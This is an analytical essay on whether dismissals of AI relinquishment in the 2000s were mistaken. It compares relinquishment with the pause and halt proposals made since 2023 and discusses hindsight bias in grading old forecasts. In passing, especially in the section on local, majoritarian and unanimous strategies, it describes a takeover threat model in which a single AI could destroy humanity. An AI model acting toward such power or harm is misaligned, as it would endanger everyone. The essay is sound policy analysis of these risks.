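# Judging the 2000s dismissals of AI relinquishment fairly, with hindsight

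## What was said against relinquishing AI, and what has happened since

AI relinquishment is the proposal that humanity refrain from building advanced artificial intelligence. It reached a wide public in April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* magazine that certain technologies, including intelligent machines, were too dangerous to develop. Several writers who took the danger seriously still dismissed relinquishment. In essays and papers published between about 2000 and 2009, they argued that humanity could never agree to it and that a failed attempt would leave the technology to the least careful developers. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has since 2023 called for a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI, and the research institute he helped found now works towards the same goal.

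Judging fairly whether the dismissals were mistaken is harder than it looks, because we know how the following quarter-century went and the writers of the 2000s did not. The answer also depends on what exactly they dismissed, since people have proposed several kinds of restraint under similar names.

### Relinquishment, pause and slowdown

Relinquishment means that everyone deliberately refrains from developing a technology, with no set end date. A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to some defined part of AI development, such as training the largest models. A slowdown is any measure that slows development without stopping it, such as limits on exporting advanced chips or a licensing agency that reviews each new system slowly.

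These proposals differ in what counts as success. A slowdown can partly succeed, and a pause succeeds if the main developers comply for the agreed period. Yudkowsky (2001) pointed out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that relinquishing AI cannot partly succeed. Opponents of cloning or genetically modified food can be content if the technology stays rare. With AI, Yudkowsky wrote, the goal is to keep it "from ever once being developed by any party", so one defector is enough to defeat the policy. A good argument against relinquishment may therefore have no force against a six-month pause, and we would learn rather little from a successful pause about whether relinquishment could work.

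People who debate the subject professionally still misunderstand one another on this point. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 blog post, summarised a debate among forecasters and activists who all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about what a "pause" was. Some wanted the leading developer to stop just before AI became dangerous and use its lead over rivals to do safety research. Others wanted development to stop until governments had set up a regulator, and a third group wanted it to stop altogether. One participant, David Manheim, was surprised at how misleading the terms had been. He thought many opponents were against something that the supporters had not suggested.

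The boundaries are also less firm than the definitions imply. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, warned that a pause might outlast its planned term, citing the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as a supposedly temporary measure that became permanent. Some halts end on a condition instead of a date. These are closer to relinquishment than to a pause, because the condition may never be met. Most of the prominent demands since 2023 are of this kind.

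### Joy's proposal and the first replies

Joy was an unlikely person to start the argument. He had cofounded Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had spent 25 years building computer networks and software. He became uneasy in 1998, after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference and reading part of a forthcoming book in which Kurzweil predicted that humans would merge with their machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped together genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030. The raw power of these technologies worried him less than the fact that their products could copy themselves and that small groups could make them from knowledge alone, without the large facilities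 and rare materials that a nuclear weapon requires.

He considered the alternatives before settling on relinquishment. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might well follow the colonists. He thought defensive shields were no safer than what they were meant to stop; an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, for instance, might itself attack the biosphere. He concluded that the only option left was to hold back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

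Joy cited biological weapons as evidence that relinquishment was possible. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them, reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to duplicate. International conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. Joy also acknowledged that the Baruch Plan of 1946, which grew out of a proposal to place nuclear weapons work under an international agency, had failed, and that the US Senate had recently rejected a treaty against nuclear tests.

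Verification was the weak part of the proposal. Joy called it difficult but soluble, and sketched a regime like the one for biological weapons, on a far larger scale. Inspectors would work in cyberspace as well as at physical sites, companies would get new protection for their trade secrets in return for openness, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct that obliged them to blow the whistle. He conceded that verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles permitted work, and that his three fields do not divide into military and commercial uses the way nuclear technology more or less did. His own premise that knowledge alone is enough to build these technologies made verification harder still, because inspectors would have no factory to visit. Nor did he specify which research on intelligent machines would have to stop, so his critics were responding to a moral appeal with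 one encouraging precedent rather than a full plan.

Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, which promoted the technological enhancement of human beings, answered within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on 7 May 2000, argued that relinquishment could not work and that it would be wrong. More wrote that six billion people had not agreed, and would not agree, to give up technologies with huge medical, material and military value. He added that states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that coercive enforcement would only turn into a dystopia. He put the chance of global success at "practically zero" and thought partial success would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful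 and the authoritarian. He thought open societies should instead move faster and work on defences as they went.

The second charge came from More, who held that delay would condemn billions of people to diseases and ageing that the new technologies might cure. He added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of human survival, that would not make it the most ethical choice, since he valued searching for knowledge and going beyond human limits above mere survival. No later event can show this ranking of values to be right or wrong. A reader may reject More's values and still find his forecast sound, or the reverse, so a verdict on the dismissals has to judge the two separately.

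Kurzweil (2000) published his own reply, *Promise and Peril*, in the trade weekly *Interactive Week* on 23 October, although More had already cited its central idea in May. Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's diagnosis and said he often found himself defending it against sceptics who thought the technologies impossible. He disagreed with Joy about what he called the granularity of relinquishment. He ruled out giving up a whole field, because no single project was driving it. Nanotechnology, he argued, was the inevitable outcome of a trend towards smaller components across all of industry, and countless teams were pursuing it for unrelated reasons. He also argued that benefits and dangers came from the same research, and on this point he quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose manifesto had also helped to alarm Joy. Because of competition, he thought, stopping would be "economic suicide"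 for a person, a firm or a country. He warned that a broad ban would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly of the expertise.

Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous designs while the field as a whole goes on. One example was a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a rule that a self-replicating machine must get its instructions from a secure central server rather than carry them itself. He cited computer viruses as a sign that societies can cope, and he estimated their damage at well under 0.1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

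These examples are sensible enough, but the ones that involve giving something up all concern nanotechnology. Kurzweil listed machines more intelligent than humans as the last of the three perils but proposed no specific line that AI researchers should refuse to cross. Neither did More, who only urged further thought about how to limit "runaway independent superintelligent AI" and remarked that AI seemed to recede with every step towards it. In the exchange of 2000, AI was mostly a side issue in an argument about self-replicating matter.

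### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI in particular. In 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed to act well towards humans. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

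Yudkowsky judged relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, mainly because Joy's "we" assumed a unity that humanity does not have. He rejected it again in a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2008, arguing that halting a technology tends to require an impossible unanimity. In *Keeping AI at bay*, a 2001 mailing-list message, he argued that even slowing AI down would increase the risk.

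The institute was then running its own project to build Friendly AI and asking for support, so its founder had a stake in the conclusion that restraint was hopeless and that the best course was to build a safe system first. That is a reason to look closely at each step of the argument, though it does not refute it.

### The revival since 2023

Restraint returned to public debate as a proposal to pause AI training. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), released on 29 March, the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments stepping in if the laboratories would not agree. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures at the release, and the total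 later passed 31,000. Fortune also noted that the letter did not specify how anyone would verify the pause.

By its own terms, the letter sought to pause one activity for six months, not AI development in general, so it had little in common with what Yudkowsky had called impossible in 2001. The laboratories did not pause. Support for the letter was weaker than the number of signatures suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the 2023 debate could find no one to defend a plain six-month pause, because people had signed the letter to express sympathy with various stronger or more specific positions.

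Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In TIME on the day of its release, he granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but objected that the letter asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on new large training runs, without exceptions, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In 2001 he had thought relinquishment hopeless because humanity was not united. In 2023 he still did not assume that everyone would agree, but he relied on the states inside an agreement to compel those outside it. Joy's article had relied on a voluntary "we", so the 2001 objection would need restating before it applied to Yudkowsky's proposal.

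MIRI changed course in the same year. Its first priority became an international agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems drastically better. MIRI told its newsletter readers that it had grown more pessimistic about making advanced AI safe in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about governments. By December 2024, it considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's staff still thought that policy efforts would very probably fail, and chose them because every other plan they knew of looked worse. The change of course therefore need not mean that they had come to think a halt much easier to achieve.

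In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, argued for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page of its online supplement, plainly contradicts the earlier view: "Humanity absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress." It gives as evidence that governments keep private companies from enriching uranium without oversight, that American regulators hold up medicines, housing and nuclear power stations (far too much, Yudkowsky and Soares think), and that every US state requires hairdressers to pass an exam. They argue that a ban on AI research could be narrow by comparison. It could allow existing chatbots and some supervised medical AI, and most people would hardly notice it.

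This only partly answers the dismissals. Nearly all the examples show a single government slowing an industry at home, which nobody in the 2000s denied was possible. Uranium is the best example, but even there several states acquired the bomb. By the standard of 2001, under which one developer anywhere is enough for failure, relinquishment failed for nuclear weapons. The supplement's more interesting suggestion is that the obstacle is what people believe, and that the technology's benefits would no longer tempt them once enough of them understood that it would kill everyone. More had taken those benefits for granted when he predicted that six billion people would refuse.

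Others at MIRI have tried to supply the detail that Joy left out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. ("Superintelligence" here means AI far more capable than humans.) The widest public backing went to a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute dates to 22 September 2025 and which became public that October. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, together with strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed. Because the ban would depend on these conditions rather than expire on a set date, the statement comes much closer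 to relinquishment than the 2023 letter did, although it applies to only one kind of AI.

None of this has produced a binding international halt. As of early December 2026, the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted remains a proposal, and voluntary restraint has, if anything, weakened. The AI company Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Critics cited that decision against it in an open statement in November, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Also in November, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management and that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. By contrast, on 30 November the office of Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham,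 published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which set out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Even if every G20 member signed it, a compact on those subjects would not amount to a halt.

Events since the 2000s can be read as evidence for or against the dismissals. The idea that More called a fantasy now has a draft agreement, a very long list of signatories and the support of the man who once rated it close to impossible, which suggests that the dismissals were wrong. Yet twenty-six years after Joy's article nobody has relinquished AI, the modest pause of 2023 did not take place, and the government with the most influence over the leading companies opposes strong regulation of any kind, which suggests just as naturally that the dismissals were right. *Relitigating the Race to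 Build Friendly AI*, a later defence of MIRI's original plan, relies on something like the second inference when it argues that people can and should try to delay matters at the margin, but that "ultimately someone is going to build it". The first inference is based on what people have come to ask for and the second on what they have obtained so far, but the dismissals were claims about what would happen if people seriously tried.

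## Turning an old judgment into a claim that can be graded

Two people who agree about everything that has happened since 2001 can still disagree about whether "relinquishment is impossible" was right, because the claim has no stated scope or time horizon. It could refer to a permanent ban, a pause or a slowdown. Someone who meant that no ban could last forever made a much safer claim than someone who meant that no ban could last ten years.

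The critics of relinquishment also gave no usable probability. More's "practically zero" and Yudkowsky's "implausible to the point of impossibility" could mean one chance in fifty or one in a million. The difference matters because a policy with one chance in fifty may be well worth trying if the alternative is extinction. The largest gap is that they did not specify how much effort toward relinquishment they were assuming. Their dismissals can be read as a plain forecast that humanity would not relinquish AI, which came true in a period when hardly anyone tried, or as a claim about what would happen if many governments tried hard, which has not been tested.

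A gradable version of the dismissal might read, "Even if the United States and China both made a ban on smarter-than-human AI a leading aim of foreign policy by 2015, the chance that nobody would build it before 2050 would be below 2%." None of the dismissals takes this form, and it would be unfair to invent numbers for their writers. But a grader can still identify the reasons the writers gave and what each reason commits them to. Yudkowsky is the best case because he explained his reasons most fully, in 2001 and again in 2008. His reasons amount to six claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

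### The argument of 2001

Yudkowsky's case against relinquishment takes up about two pages (section 6.2.2) of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical work on how to design a benevolent AI. It comes between an argument against regulation and an argument for what he called selective support, which means choosing a preferred technology and trying to speed up its development.

He contrasted cloning with AI, which he called a "catalytic" technology. This contrast leads to the unanimity claim that halting AI works only if every capable actor complies indefinitely. The claim rests on the premise that one AI, built by one party, would be enough to matter, which he did not defend in this section. Elsewhere in the work, he thought it possible that AI would very quickly improve far beyond the human level.

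The coordination claim is that such compliance requires "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". Yudkowsky argued that a "we" that could decide not to develop AI could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. He proposed the worldwide relinquishment of nuclear weapons as a test case for anyone who hoped to stop the growth of computing power instead. These comparisons prove less than he wanted. To democratise every country, dictators would have to give up power they already hold, whereas a ban on AI would require people to refrain from building something that does not exist yet. Nuclear disarmament is the closest parallel, but most countries have never acquired nuclear weapons, and that is easier than giving up weapons that one's rivals also possess.

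He also conceded that the United States, "or even the US and most of the other nations of the world", might adopt an official policy against AI. He denied only that this would be enough, so he would not be refuted if most governments signed a treaty against AI next year.

Yudkowsky thought a ban on AI would not be enough, because it would not stop Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to double in power every couple of years. AI would come within reach of non-compliant states, then of factions, "then of a lone hacker in a basement", and it might eventually emerge by accident. This is the cheap-hardware claim, and he explained the mechanism a few pages earlier. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line, far above human ability in 2001 but sinking as computers improve. The best AI projects of the day form a row of peaks below the line, and AI arrives when the line touches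 the highest peak. Faster computers do not help anyone understand how to make an AI friendly, so each year of delay would make building AI easier relative to building it safely.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need, and he didn't say how long it would take for the ability to build one to spread from states to a lone hacker. A ban among states is nearly worthless if that takes ten years, but it allows a lifetime of extra work on safety if the spread takes eighty.

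The wrong-hands claim is that a failed or partial ban leaves AI to less careful builders and harms safety work. Yudkowsky considered two ways this could happen. A movement that changed public opinion but not the law would spread the idea that AI is evil, and researchers would become less willing to listen to a theory of Friendly AI. A movement strong enough to start banning AI would cripple the academic spread of that theory, drive projects out of public view and "hand the advantage to noncompliant nations or factions". He added that such bans would "considerably slow down AI relative to computing power", which he counted as a further harm. This is important for a grader because it shows that in 2001 Yudkowsky believed a political movement could slow AI down, and objected that the slowdown would do damage.

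Finally, the comparative claim is that effort is better spent on building safe AI first than on restraint. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had created the Singularity Institute because they believed Friendly AI was "the best technological challenge to confront first". His main argument was that people who support a favoured technology start to do some good at once, while a campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it wins considerable political power. The comparative claim does not depend on relinquishment being impossible, since a ban could have had a fair chance and Friendly AI a better one. It could also be false if both were hopeless and some other plan was available.

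In the debate published as *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a critic of the institute's strategy described such a plan, in which society would use cloning or embryo selection to raise many more geniuses and try to delay all significant AI projects until they were old enough to work on the problem. A defender of the strategy replied that existing geniuses had done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. In his 2001 policy chapter, Yudkowsky compared only relinquishment, regulation and selective support, and did not consider delay as part of a larger plan.

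Much of the rest of section 6.2.2 is about psychology. Yudkowsky thought that people propose relinquishment because a threat makes them want to do something, anything, and because they flinch from accepting that some risks are unavoidable. A grader should leave this aside, since a policy that people favour for bad reasons may still work. But Yudkowsky also made one prediction here, that advocates of relinquishment would be unlikely to accept or plan for the possibility of failure. MIRI's staff, who now campaign for a halt and expect to fail, are at least a partial exception.

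### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky (2008) put the argument in a more general form in sections 10 and 12 of his chapter on AI and global risk. He sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to do a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations, to behave in a certain way. A unanimous strategy can be catastrophically defeated by "individual defectors or small groups".

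Yudkowsky called unanimous strategies unworkable, without further argument, and remarked that people propose them anyway. He thought local strategies were ordinarily the most plausible. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than bringing about a global political change, though he described such a change as "not impossible to push through".

Yudkowsky then applied the scheme to technologies. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is "a difficult majoritarian strategy", and halting a technology "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". He used "impossible" only for halting, and even there "tends to" leaves room for exceptions, so it is a misreading to cite the chapter for the view that nothing could slow AI down. He recommended that people think less about whether to develop a technology and more about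 how much they can realistically speed it up or slow it down, and which technologies they would like to see arrive first.

Many prohibitions survive a few violations, but Yudkowsky gave a technical reason why halting AI would require unanimity. A majoritarian strategy works only if a single defector cannot cause a global catastrophe, and he argued that people can no more decide whether one AI could do so than they can decide the speed of light. If the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones, ordinary legislation might be enough, such as requiring researchers to report their safety strategies. But he thought sharp jumps in the intelligence of AI systems were likely. The first AI past some threshold could then settle the outcome for everyone, and one team would have to get Friendly AI right at the first attempt.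 In the worst case, one AI could destroy humanity and no AI could prevent people from building more of them. Everyone would then have to refrain from building AI forever, and Yudkowsky compared waiting for someone to break the ban to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

The unanimity claim is therefore partly a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and readers who expect gradual progress have less reason to accept it. It is also ambiguous about whether everyone must consent to a ban or only comply with it. Even if one defector can cause a disaster, a few powerful states may be able to stop all the others, provided that they can find them and that there are not too many. How many there are depends on the cheap-hardware claim. Diplomats have sometimes reached agreements among small groups of rivals, which might be enough if only a handful of governments and companies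 can build dangerous AI, but not if any competent programmer can do it, because inspectors would never find them all. Without the cheap-hardware claim, both the unanimity claim and the coordination claim would be much less discouraging.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that he could imagine regulations that effectively controlled a small set of ultra-expensive computers, but he would not have relied on them, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He argued that efforts against nuclear proliferation can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw materials for AI were already in wristwatches and dishwashers, and only missing knowledge kept people from the dangerous stage. He thought limiting the use of supercomputers for AI research would be of "dubious benefit" and that the whole AI community would resist it. He would not have put much effort into resisting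 it himself, because he did not expect careful builders to need supercomputers.

The time claim, that AI will arrive before a political movement for restraint could succeed, is partly an inference. Yudkowsky came closest to it when he granted that majoritarian strategies can occasionally succeed "if you have decades in which to do your work". A movement has to grow from nothing into a recognised force and then defeat its opponents, and history books mostly leave out the many movements that never got that far. The other half of the claim comes from the Singularity Institute's website, where the institute's best guess in October 2000 was that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Anyone who believed both things would conclude that a movement didn't have the decades it needed.

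The two halves do not fit together perfectly. The institute called its dates a guess that depended heavily on funding, and they concerned only its own project. Yudkowsky did not repeat them when he wrote about majoritarian strategies several years later. He also had a reason to hurry even if AI was not close. In *The Plan to Singularity*, an early planning document, he set 2010 as the target for completing the project and preferred 2005. He explained that 2010 was not the most likely date but the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, of which nanotechnology worried him most. A fair grader will hold the time claim against him less firmly than the claims he put in writing.

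### How far the proposals of 2023 are the same thing

Specifying the scope and duration of the later proposals makes their differences clearer. The table below compares three of them with relinquishment as Yudkowsky described it in 2001.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Whose compliance it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment (2001) | Any development of AI | For ever | Everyone able to build AI |
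| Open letter (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All key developers, with governments stepping in if they refuse |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium (March 2023) | New large training runs | Indefinitely | Enough states to compel the rest |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Unspecified |

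In Yudkowsky's 2008 terms, the six-month pause proposed in the open letter was at most a majoritarian strategy, a kind he had rated difficult. A defector would have made the pause less valuable but would not have caused it to fail catastrophically, and computers would hardly have become cheaper in that time. The fact that the laboratories did not pause therefore does little to confirm the dismissals.

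Yudkowsky's own proposal is much closer to what he had dismissed, since it is worldwide and has no end date. It differs in what it forbids, because an inspector can look for a data centre full of specialised chips but not for an idea in a programmer's head. In effect, Yudkowsky was now asking governments to control the kind of ultra-expensive machine that he had thought hardly worth controlling in 2008. He had changed his mind about what a dangerous project needs as well as about politics. His reliance on enforcement also answers part of the coordination claim.

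Cheaper hardware could still undermine such a moratorium in the long run. If computing power keeps getting cheaper during the ban, work that requires a large data centre today will require a smaller one later. This is less of a problem for the Statement on Superintelligence, because its ban would end once its conditions are met. If that took thirty years, it would not matter that a lone programmer could break the ban after sixty. But nobody can predict when scientists would reach agreement, so the ban might need to last much longer than its supporters hope.

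More recent writers have sometimes stated the conditions on which such judgments depend. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* compares a global moratorium with cooperative development and the pursuit of strategic advantage. Its ratings vary with how soon very powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to align (to make it pursue the goals its developers intend). Cooperative development rates highest if AI is distant and alignment is fairly easy. Pursuing strategic advantage becomes more viable if AI arrives soon or alignment is moderately difficult, particularly when international cooperation looks unlikely. A reader who disagrees can point to the condition that seems wrong, which isn't possible when a writer only says "impossible".

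### How earlier audits handled vague predictions

Grading is easiest when forecasts give dates and numbers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared such forecasts with 18 months of progress. The largest underestimates came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but also expected too little progress, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd also checked his own numerical forecasts, made in March 2025, of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. AI progressed faster than they implied.

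Grading numerical forecasts still involves choices. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median 2025 forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The verdict on forecasters therefore depends on which tests and period the grader selects. It also depends on the method of averaging. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored a detailed scenario they had helped to write. They estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories. Using individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They judged the scenario's qualitative predictions separately and found most of them on pace.

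This method can grade only one part of the 2000s argument, the institute's guess about its own AI. No AI had surpassed human intelligence by the end of 2020, which is evidence about the time claim but hardly any about the other five. The rest of the argument can't be graded this way because it gives no dates or numbers and concerns a policy that nobody has carried out.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, developed tools for awkward predictions like these. They counted every falsifiable statement about the future of AI as a prediction, including statements that something is impossible. The law of conservation of energy, for example, implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. They distinguished four types of prediction (dated outcomes, scenarios, plans, and a mixed group of problems and general statements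 about the field) and six methods of making them, from causal models to the judgment of people speaking outside their expertise. They then tried to extract a testable claim from each argument and uncover the assumptions behind it.

The claim extracted from an old judgment is often much weaker than the original seemed. Armstrong and colleagues discuss an argument by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A machine might still beat every human in every situation that humans will ever encounter, so the argument doesn't rule out advanced AI, even though it first seems to. Similarly, Yudkowsky's reasons for "relinquishment is impossible" allow for a long delay, and even for a ban that most countries sign, although the phrase seems to exclude any future in which people hold AI back.

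Most of the hidden assumptions are in the cheap-hardware claim. Armstrong and colleagues test a model by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well on this test as long as technological civilisation survives, although it may also require a free market. But they point out that a forecaster who predicts AI from Moore's law still relies on personal judgment for the step from a given amount of computing power to a working AI. Yudkowsky's argument that cheaper hardware would eventually let a lone hacker build AI depends on that step. The coordination claim does worse, because great powers' willingness to cooperate varies with their leaders and with events. An alarming AI accident in 2005 might have changed it considerably.

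By this classification, the dismissals draw on an extrapolated trend, on analogies with nuclear weapons and world hunger, and on the judgment of people who were not experts in international politics. Armstrong and colleagues would give non-experts no credit for reputation and judge only their arguments. They also expect little of experts when a task is unique, concerns human behaviour and offers no feedback. Predicting whether governments could agree to halt AI has all three features. As a safeguard, they suggest imagining that someone else had made the prediction, such as Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury. This is useful when judging Yudkowsky, because his later change of position makes it hard to read the early texts neutrally.

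One of their case studies resembles the present problem. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, the organisers said that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in two months. Armstrong and colleagues judged the proposal by what the organisers could have known. They found a well-structured plan by the best experts available, and concluded that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day, though it was wildly wrong. Their main criticism was that it lacked qualifications. Yudkowsky had reached a similar verdict in the 2008 chapter. He thought the organisers made a genuine mistake by writing that an advance "can be made", but he would not have objected to "might". "How were they to know?" he asked. By his own standard, a grader may object to the word "impossible" even if no halt ever takes place.

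Armstrong and colleagues' approach suits a strategic judgment better than Todd's. Todd needs an outcome for each forecast, and ideally many of them, but a judgment about an untried policy supplies none. Its premises and logic can still be inspected, though the result depends more on the grader. Armstrong and colleagues admit that clarifying assumptions is more an art than a science, and they warn against the debating trick of stretching an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. A hostile grader could stretch "impossible" until any successful arms treaty refutes it, and a friendly one could narrow it to the truism that no law lasts forever. Yudkowsky's texts support neither reading. He held that a halt would fail because it would have to bind everyone able to build AI, permanently, while their number kept growing.

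## Hindsight bias and outcome bias

A grader who has extracted a clear claim from a 2001 text still knows what happened over the next twenty-five years, and that knowledge can distort the grade in two ways. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient dies. A colleague who reviews the case may feel that the risk was obviously higher than 8%. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely or foreseeable an outcome was once we know it. Another colleague may accept the 8% figure and still think worse of the recommendation than if the patient had lived. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even though the decider knew the same things either way.

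Someone grading the dismissals of AI relinquishment can easily show either bias. They are probably showing hindsight bias if they feel that any sensible person in 2001 could have foreseen today's campaign for a halt. If they admit that it was hard to foresee but mark Yudkowsky down because he later had to reverse himself, they are showing outcome bias.

### How an outcome comes to look likely

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper, described giving Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage concerned the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group estimated the probability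 of each ending from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. Three of the four therefore believed something false, so Fischhoff could separate the effect of believing in an outcome from the effect of its being true.

Students who had not read an ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, and students who believed that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The Gurkhas did not win, but students who believed they had gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had not read an ending. Fischhoff also used three other events: a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as likelier when they believed it had occurred. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds,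 and the odds rose most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

The supposed ending also changed which facts the students thought important. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no ending. The fact could support either outcome, since the reverses suggest a British defeat and the caution suggests an eventual British victory.

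Fischhoff tested whether people can set a known outcome aside, as a fair grader tries to do. He told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too likely on average, which was not significantly better than the 10.8 points for students who had no such instruction. Another 94 students had to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had been told an outcome overestimated how likely the others had thought it, by 8.7 points on average. Anyone who asks what a reasonable person could have expected of arms control in 2001 faces much the same task as these 94 students.

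People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and of fifteen for his visit to the Soviet Union. Some time after the trips, the researchers asked them without warning to reproduce their estimates. About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

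These errors made the past look less surprising than it had been. The students believed that 10% of the events they had originally rated at 0% had occurred, but very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had occurred. This is a reason to judge the dismissals by dated texts rather than by anyone's memory of what people thought in 2001, including the memories of the people who wrote the texts. The 10% figure is also a reason to be suspicious of the word "impossible", whatever has happened in AI since, although the figure itself does not carry over to AI because the students were guessing about a diplomatic trip.

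Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, reviewed this research, which by then ran to more than 800 papers, and divided the bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering an earlier judgment, which the Association for Psychological Science's *‘I Knew It All Along…Didn’t I?’* phrases as "I said it would happen". Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could personally have seen it coming. The levels build on each other, but a grader can avoid one and still show another. Someone who rereads what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 won't misremember it, but may still think that the absence of a halt was inevitable, or that the revival of the idea was foreseeable.

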